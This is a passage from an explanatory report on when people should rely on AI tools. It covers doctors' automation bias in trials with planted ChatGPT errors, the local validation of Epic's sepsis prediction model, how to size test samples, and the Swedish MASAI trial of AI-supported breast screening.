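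The results can't be converted into the two rates of appropriate reliance, because the researchers did not ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice. We therefore can't distinguish a doctor who gave up a right answer from one who never had it. The study also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether a tool with errors in half its recommendations leaves doctors worse off than no tool. The random assignment does establish that the planted errors lowered the scores. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves and measured how doctors responded to them.

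### Expertise and training as protection

Doctors in the trial over-relied on the model despite their medical degrees and 20 hours of AI training. The training may still have helped, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have lost more than the 14 points these doctors lost.

Other research on training has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 doctors, all of whom had also received AI training. Without an untrained group, the trial can show what trained doctors do with a language model but cannot isolate the effect of the training. Medical schools are starting this training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on diagnosis in a web application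 with a built-in chatbot. According to the paper, evidence on automation bias at this stage of training remains limited.

Training could teach doctors to recognise the signs of a bad recommendation, or it could only make them more suspicious of all recommendations. To find out which its course does, a hospital could give doctors practice cases with a mix of right and wrong recommendations, ask for their own diagnosis before showing each recommendation, and tell each doctor how often they followed the right ones and how often the wrong ones. This would cost little more than the cases themselves, and it would give doctors feedback about their mistakes that ordinary work often fails to provide.

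Long experience with the task itself seems to help more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

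| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were right (first column), the three groups performed almost identically, so a manager who looks only at results from a good tool can't tell which staff would catch its mistakes. This makes it risky to give the checking to junior staff on the grounds that the tool has been performing well.

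### What written cases cannot show

It is hard to say whether doctors would rely on wrong advice more or less in a clinic. The trial's registration lists several reasons to expect more over-reliance there, including lack of time, fatigue at the end of a long shift and financial pressure to work fast. But a doctor with a real patient has chances to discover a mistake that a written case doesn't offer, such as examining the patient again, ordering a test, asking a colleague, or noticing a week later that the treatment isn't working.

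The order in which a doctor receives information also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. These give the doctor everything she needs, including whatever contradicts the bad advice. In a consultation, she has to decide what to ask, and if an early suggestion points her towards the wrong disease, she may never ask the question that would have revealed the error.

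Errors were also unusually common in the Pakistani trial, with three in six cases, so a doctor who noticed one may have distrusted later recommendations. In a clinic, a good tool might give sound advice for months before its first serious mistake. Dratsch's experiment imitated this a little by starting with ten correct suggestions, but they took up only part of one session.

One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose consultations were supported by a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who had no such support. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the two sets of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence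 that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway, copying it would not change the notes. The comparison is reassuring about how doctors behaved with that chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a bad recommendation, which studies can test by planting errors.

### Explanations

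A tool that gives reasons lets a doctor examine its argument as well as its conclusion. In principle, this should make the doctor more likely to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis too.

Experiments on whether explanations help people judge AI advice have had mixed results. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues describe two ways explanations have backfired. Bansal and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations misled people into believing wrong advice was reliable. Other work by Cabitza and colleagues found that incoherent or irrelevant explanations made people wary of the AI, so they ignored its advice even when it was right. But Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance. There is less evidence about doctors who use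 language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research has concentrated on whether the models' diagnoses are correct and has neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some explanations make an answer easier to check than others do. Suppose a tool suggests kidney failure. If it explains that "creatinine has doubled since Tuesday", a doctor can look up the blood result in seconds, and if the result isn't there, she has caught an error. "The overall presentation is consistent with renal impairment" gives her nothing to verify and mainly makes the advice sound better. Neither explanation reveals what the tool left out, such as a drug interaction.

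### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score is meant to help users check a tool's doubtful answers carefully and accept the rest quickly. As with the on-screen warnings at Pinsent Masons, this works only if the answers marked as doubtful are wrong more often than the others.

Fregosi and colleagues tested how people respond when some of an AI's confidence labels are misleading. They gave 184 members of the public 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for half the puzzles. For eight puzzles the label was well calibrated, meaning that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. For seven the label was reversed, and for the other five it was medium. Nobody told the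 participants that some labels were misleading.

| | Well-calibrated labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points (18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The odds ratios compare how often people made each mistake with how often they avoided it, so a figure above 1 means they made it more often than not. The ratios show how the labels affected each mistake, though they are not the two rates themselves. People gave up right answers for wrong advice more readily when that advice carried a high-confidence label. The labels had a larger effect when right advice was marked low-confidence, and most people with a wrong first answer rejected it. A badly calibrated score can therefore do the most harm by making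 people reject good advice, which a manager who worries only about over-reliance would overlook.

Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, since each had a fixed label and everyone saw them in the same order. The participants were also lay people, and in a pilot, people got only about 26% of the puzzles right without help. A cardiologist reading an ECG has much more knowledge to check a label against.

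*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from the Pakistani group, tested a version of this remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups faced the errors, and only one got help spotting them. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

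The doctors with the extra signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here for a measure that helps practising doctors, although the benefit could be very small. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors and how much from accepting good recommendations with more confidence. It also doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

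The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models had little reason to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake, perhaps because many medical texts contain it, other models may well make it too and give it a green light. Before relying on such a system, a hospital would want to know how often the light turned red on naturally occurring errors and on sound advice.

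A supplier can also warn users about a tool's general weaknesses. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, people warned about rotated and blurred photographs rated their trust in individual predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average. The average was about 67 for people who had seen neither the warning nor any example predictions. The warning may have raised trust because disclosing a fault makes a system seem more honest. The examples may also explain part of the difference, since people who had seen examples without the warning did not differ reliably in trust from either group. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained more of the variation in ratings than what the researchers had told them beforehand. The experiment measured trust, not whether anyone acted on a prediction, so it doesn't show how the warning affects either rate.

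### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who reads the model's recommendation first may interpret the whole case to fit it. If she commits to a diagnosis beforehand, a wrong recommendation will at least conflict with her diagnosis, and she can use the disagreement to decide what to recheck.

*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), is the classic test of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people must engage with a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) note in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* that people found these interfaces less useful than ones that let them act quickly. That is a practical problem, because staff who dislike a safeguard will look for ways around it.

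Researchers often have people answer before they see the advice, as in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but usually just to measure who changes their mind. An experiment in which everyone answers first can't show how much answering first helps.

The logic puzzles show that answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't sufficient protection. Every participant did this, and confident wrong advice still led some of them to abandon right answers. Many also kept a wrong answer when the AI was right but its confidence label was low. Committing to an answer may have made them more stubborn, but we can't know without a comparison group that saw the advice first.

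Even so, deciding before consulting the tool seems worth trying for consequential diagnoses, because it takes a doctor perhaps a minute to write down her leading diagnosis and the finding that would change her mind. If the tool disagrees, she can check that finding instead of wondering whether to trust the tool. Once the true diagnosis is known, the hospital can also use her note to see whether the tool changed her mind and whether she was right to change it.

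The method suits a case that a doctor can assess herself in a few minutes. It is much less practical when the tool has summarized 80 papers, since forming an independent view would mean reading the papers herself.

### Approving a finished summary

Islam and colleagues built a system that helps researchers produce systematic reviews, which use a documented method to find and combine the evidence on a question. Language models draft the research questions and search terms, analyse the papers and write a report. The system stops at three checkpoints, where a person must approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report.

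Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers with a background in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes. In a questionnaire afterward, they rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept the system's output unchecked.

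The 22 were only stating their willingness after a short demonstration, and nobody observed how they would handle a review that carried their own names. The study also didn't measure the summaries' accuracy, so it can't show that this much trust was excessive. People might check more or less carefully than their ratings suggest, depending on how much the work matters and how close the deadline is.

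The answers give reason to doubt self-reported benefits. People who trusted the unchecked output more also expected to save more time, with a modest rank correlation of 0.30. None of them had completed a full review, and the questionnaire did not let them answer that they would save no time or lose time. Both their trust and the savings they expected may partly reflect a general enthusiasm for AI. A firm would have the same problem if it decided how much checking to require by asking staff how useful they find a tool.

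Experience made no detectable difference. Among participants who described themselves as researchers, 30% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 43.5% of the others, but there were so few participants that this gap could easily be due to chance.

Islam and colleagues regard their checkpoints as a form of cognitive forcing. The final one is a weak form, because the user sees the finished report before deciding anything about it and can proceed with a single confirmation. The partner at Pinsent Masons approved the first letter in much the same way. Islam and colleagues suggest making some checkpoints more demanding, such as by requiring the user to open a cited source or check specific claims against the evidence. They would use these only where an error would do the most harm, such as in the choice of papers and the final synthesis. They have not yet tested whether people who must open the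 source also read it.

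## The hospital sepsis alert that had to be tested locally

The doctors in the Pakistani trials could read a recommendation and check it for errors, but the Epic Sepsis Model produces only a number between 0 and 100. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, built the model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The software recalculates each patient's score about every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

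A nurse who receives an alert can't tell whether it is right, because the patient may develop sepsis tomorrow or not at all. Her hospital can find out how often alerts are right by comparing thousands of scores with what later happened to the patients.

### The test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within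 six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

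The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients. Those 183 amount to one for every 38 patients flagged.

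Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* includes a reply from an Epic spokesperson, who said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Michigan's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

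In a fuller version of the statement published by TechTarget, Epic argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit if staff can cope with the other 6,788 alerts. Epic also denied that the model was secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula. But administrators can't tell from the formula how often it will be right about the patients on a particular ward.

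These results are for the original model. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### Why a tool can do well where it was built and badly elsewhere

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), he explains that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would notice and when.

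The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this problem label leakage. An accountant would have the same problem with a fraud detector that used "referred to the investigations team" as an input. The detector would look accurate on old files, but investigators would learn nothing from it that they didn't already suspect.

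Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. They calculated the first version's accuracy three times, discarding more of the late scores each time. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
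|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. When a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance.

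Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Early in a stay the model has less data about the patient, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders as inputs, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the decline in Epic's model might therefore have happened even without leakage. Whatever the cause, the drop is a problem for a hospital that wants earlier warnings.

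The model's performance also depends on a hospital's patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. A model that works well at a small community hospital may therefore work poorly at a cancer centre, even if both use the same software and definition of sepsis.

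### The redesigned model

Epic changed much of what its critics had objected to. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. The second version also lets a hospital retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

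| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. This time Epic's figures were also a fair guide to the AUROC, but a hospital could not have used them to choose its threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

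Michigan's figures are also worse than they look. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to use it. They judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11%, 7% and 6% of alerts were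 correct, in that order. The quality-reporting definition had the highest AUROC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Sepsis-3, because it counted fewer than half as many sepsis cases.

The recent studies conflict on whether the new version still depends on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site when they counted only scores from before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline and contrast this with Kamran's result. Their description seems too generous, because their AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. In Kamran's data, a lactate order was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of cases. However, a second measure of accuracy improved in Dutta's comparison, so the mix of patients may have changed as well.

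Researchers disagree more sharply about how to count results. Most studies give each patient one result, using the highest score before sepsis or discharge. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, and got an AUROC of 0.86 for a copy without local training. They then tested repeatedly during each stay whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

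Similar tests of locally trained copies gave AUROCs of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.85 at Wong's four sites. Local training may explain some of the gap, but Tuttle and colleagues also averaged their results differently. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, so a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

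### How many alerts will be correct

The share of correct alerts depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves alone, and *prevalence* is how common the condition is. The formula is

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

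At Tufts, 1,049 of 31,951 stays (3.3%) involved sepsis. With a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of those stays (its sensitivity), or about 650. Its specificity was 87.6%, so it also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, or about 3,832. About 650 of 4,482 alerts were therefore correct, or 14.5%.

False alarms outnumber correct alerts because far more patients don't have sepsis than do. If the model had caught every case with the same specificity, only 22% of alerts would have been correct. Raising specificity to 95% and leaving sensitivity at 62% would have helped more, with 30% of alerts correct.

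Prevalence also has a large effect. With Tufts' sensitivity and specificity, 36% of alerts would be correct on a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis, but only 5% on a ward where 1% do. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change as well, because the model is less accurate at distinguishing among very sick patients. A buyer who hears that a tool is "88% specific" should ask how common the problem is among her own cases, then calculate what share of alerts would be correct.

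### Testing a closed tool

A professional can test a tool like this without understanding its formula. She needs the tool's output on her own cases and, for each case, an outcome determined without the tool. For example, a law firm considering a tool that flags unusual contract clauses could run it on contracts its lawyers reviewed last year.

The outcome a tool is tested against needs more care than it usually gets. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that, under Sepsis-3, patients count as having sepsis only if a doctor eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed does not count as a miss for the model. Likewise, last year's contract reviews won't include a clause that the lawyers overlooked. Someone should therefore re-examine a sample of the cases that both the staff and the tool passed.

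The test should also match what the tool is for. If the hospital wants earlier treatment, it should not count an alert as a success if it arrives after clinicians have started antibiotics.

Ideally the tool runs silently, scoring live cases without showing the scores to anyone responsible for them. Otherwise, the response to an alert can make it look correct. A nurse who sees it may ask for cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested the model silently. At Wong's four sites the alerts were live, though the researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is reassuring.

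A silent test compares the tool's predictions with patients' outcomes, whereas the parallel runs actuaries use compare a new tool with the old method. A silent test can't show whether the tool helps patients, which would take a trial of the tool in use. Dutta and colleagues mention only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the model's alerts. But the study relied on billing codes and compared two periods, so the odds may have fallen only because staff recorded more mild cases.

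Before seeing any results, the organisation should write down what would count as a pass, because a team that sets its standard afterwards can easily persuade itself that the result was what it wanted all along. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital team that set targets in advance for its own emergency department alert. An earlier tool had performed worse than expected, and clinicians had stopped engaging with alerts after too many false positives. The team set targets of 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. The new alert beat the false-positive target but reached only 76% sensitivity, because the team had chosen a threshold that would limit alerts. Since the targets were explicit, anyone can see this trade-off.

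The share of alerts that must be correct depends on what staff are expected to do in response. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% should be correct, while Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than 50% were. A hospital that wanted to start antibiotics in response to an alert should probably have rejected the model, but one that wanted a nurse to take a two-minute look could reasonably accept one correct alert in eight. If an organisation uses the test to choose its threshold, it should check that threshold on new cases, because the one that performed best may have done so partly by luck.

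Overall figures can also hide groups for whom the tool works badly. Among Tufts patients without sepsis, the model flagged 32% of those over 69 but under 1% of those younger than 34. It caught only 19 of 54 sepsis cases in patients younger than 34. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for young adults could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 49%, but even 49% is worryingly low. Some groups are too small to evaluate. Under each of two sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues used, there was only one case among 1,397 obstetric admissions, and the AUROC was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under the other.

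A model needs to be tested again after an update. When journalists asked Epic about a critical study from 2023, the company replied that the study did not reflect the updated model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. A supplier can say this about any earlier study once it has released a new version, and it may well be right, but good results for the old version don't carry over to the new one either.

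If an organisation keeps its test cases, it can rerun them within days of an update, as long as the supplier hasn't used them to retrain the tool. It should add recent cases as well, because its patients and working practices change even when the software doesn't. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy weekly and saw no drift, but they followed the tool for less than six months. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates so that the organisation knows when to retest.

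### How many cases are enough

Suppose a firm checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%, or about 3/*n*. So 60 clean outputs are compatible with an error rate of about 5%, and 300 with about 1%. The solicitor's example used 480 outputs because 3 ÷ 480 is one in 160.

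One error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 8% for 60 outputs and 1.6% for 300. Small checks prove less than people tend to assume. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly. Even if they found no mistakes, the queries could have been wrong about 8% of the time.

For a tool that makes frequent errors, like the sepsis model, the aim of testing is to estimate its error rate. If the model catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 50% and 70%. With sepsis in 3.3% of stays, a hospital needs about 3,000 stays to collect 100 cases. The three Tufts hospitals reach that number in about a week, but a small hospital might need months.

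The 3/*n* rule assumes the checker recognises every error. If she finds only 80% of them, the error rate could be as high as about 1.25% even if 300 outputs appear clean. The rule also assumes the outputs are independent. At Michigan, the new model produced a median of 93 scores per patient, so 300 scores might come from only three or four people. Three hundred clauses from five contracts have the same weakness, so the firm should sample contracts instead.

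Errors are most dangerous when they cluster in rare cases. A random sample of 300 Tufts stays would include about ten with sepsis. A tool that never sent an alert would be right about the other 290, or 97% of the sample, but would miss all the patients with sepsis. The hospital should therefore sample patients with and without sepsis separately. Even if the tool caught all the sepsis cases in a sample of ten, it could still miss about a quarter of sepsis cases overall.

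That remedy works only if somebody knows which rare cases to look for. Suppose a tool always fails on one unusual type of case that makes up 0.5% of the work. A random sample of 300 cases has a 22% chance of including none of that type. The firm would then conclude, correctly, that the overall error rate is probably below 1%, even though the rate for clients with that type of case is 100%. The firm should therefore test the tool on both a random sample and cases that experienced staff expect it to get wrong.

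## Breast screening, where trust rests on a trial

A hospital can test a sepsis alert on last year's patients because it soon finds out which of them developed sepsis. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer wait much longer to learn whether they were right. If a radiologist recalls a woman for further tests, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist and an AI tool both consider her mammogram (a breast X-ray) clear, nobody can confirm it that day. The radiologist learns that they were wrong only if a tumour appears later, often before her next screening, which in Sweden is 18 to 24 months away.

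Doctors call a tumour that appears in this gap an interval cancer. Even an interval cancer doesn't prove that the earlier reading was wrong. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who went back to the screening images found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%). If an AI tool had passed those 82 images, a careful radiologist would have had no grounds for overruling it.

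Interval cancers are also too rare for a radiologist to learn much about her tools from them. If she reads 5,000 examinations a year, about eight would be followed by an interval cancer over the next two years, at the rates in the Swedish trial described below.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign women to screening with or without AI and count the cancers in each group. They don't need to know which individual readings were right or how the software produced its scores. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them alike in other respects, so a clear difference in results must come from how the women were screened. The trial can justify relying on the whole procedure, including the software, its thresholds, the radiologists and the rules about who reads what, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI is right about any particular woman.

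### The Swedish trial

The largest such trial is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial assigned 105,934 women to groups at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer made the assignments after staff had taken the images. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

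In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, which is standard in European screening. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Available after the radiologist's own reading |
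| 10 | Two | Available after the radiologist's own reading |

The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. This partly follows the practice of deciding before seeing the advice. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the reading, so that radiologists would be slower to recall low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. Radiologists were told to recall the riskiest 1% or so of women unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed for 342 examinations, and those women got the standard double reading.

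The interval cancer results came later, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines the two papers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
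| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the advantage had looked smaller after the first 80,033 women, when radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more as they saw the results of recalls. Chance could also explain the change.

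The main question was whether halving the number of readers would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had decided that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate 20% higher than under double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly, but the result doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41).

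In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The trial can't support this, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. But a programme short of radiologists can benefit without a reduction if it saves a large amount of reading time without letting many more cancers through, and the evidence for that is good.

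The value of the extra cancers found at screening is harder to judge. The AI group had 76 more of them, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and finding the dangerous ones two years early could save lives. But some might never have caused harm, and treating those would only hurt the patients.

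Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring evidence on whether the extra cancers found with AI would have caused harm. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less, and no more of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the question either, because finding a harmless tumour at screening also raises sensitivity. Longer follow-up would help, especially if it showed fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening.

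### Where the evidence stops

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% for the older version. Under MASAI's rules, this apparent improvement would also change which women get a second reader.

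The trial also used mammography machines from a single manufacturer, in a programme that recalls only about 2% of women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. Swedish clinics don't record race or ethnicity, so the researchers couldn't check whether the procedure works equally well for different ethnic groups.

Even with 105,934 women, the trial was too small to answer some questions about types of cancer. Radiologists with AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The confidence interval runs from about half as many to a quarter more, so the difference could be due to chance or a real weakness.

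*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two trials that used AI in other ways. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the pair found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (0% to 9%). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each examination, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. The review calculates a pooled figure for the three trials but advises against using it, because they were designed to answer different questions.

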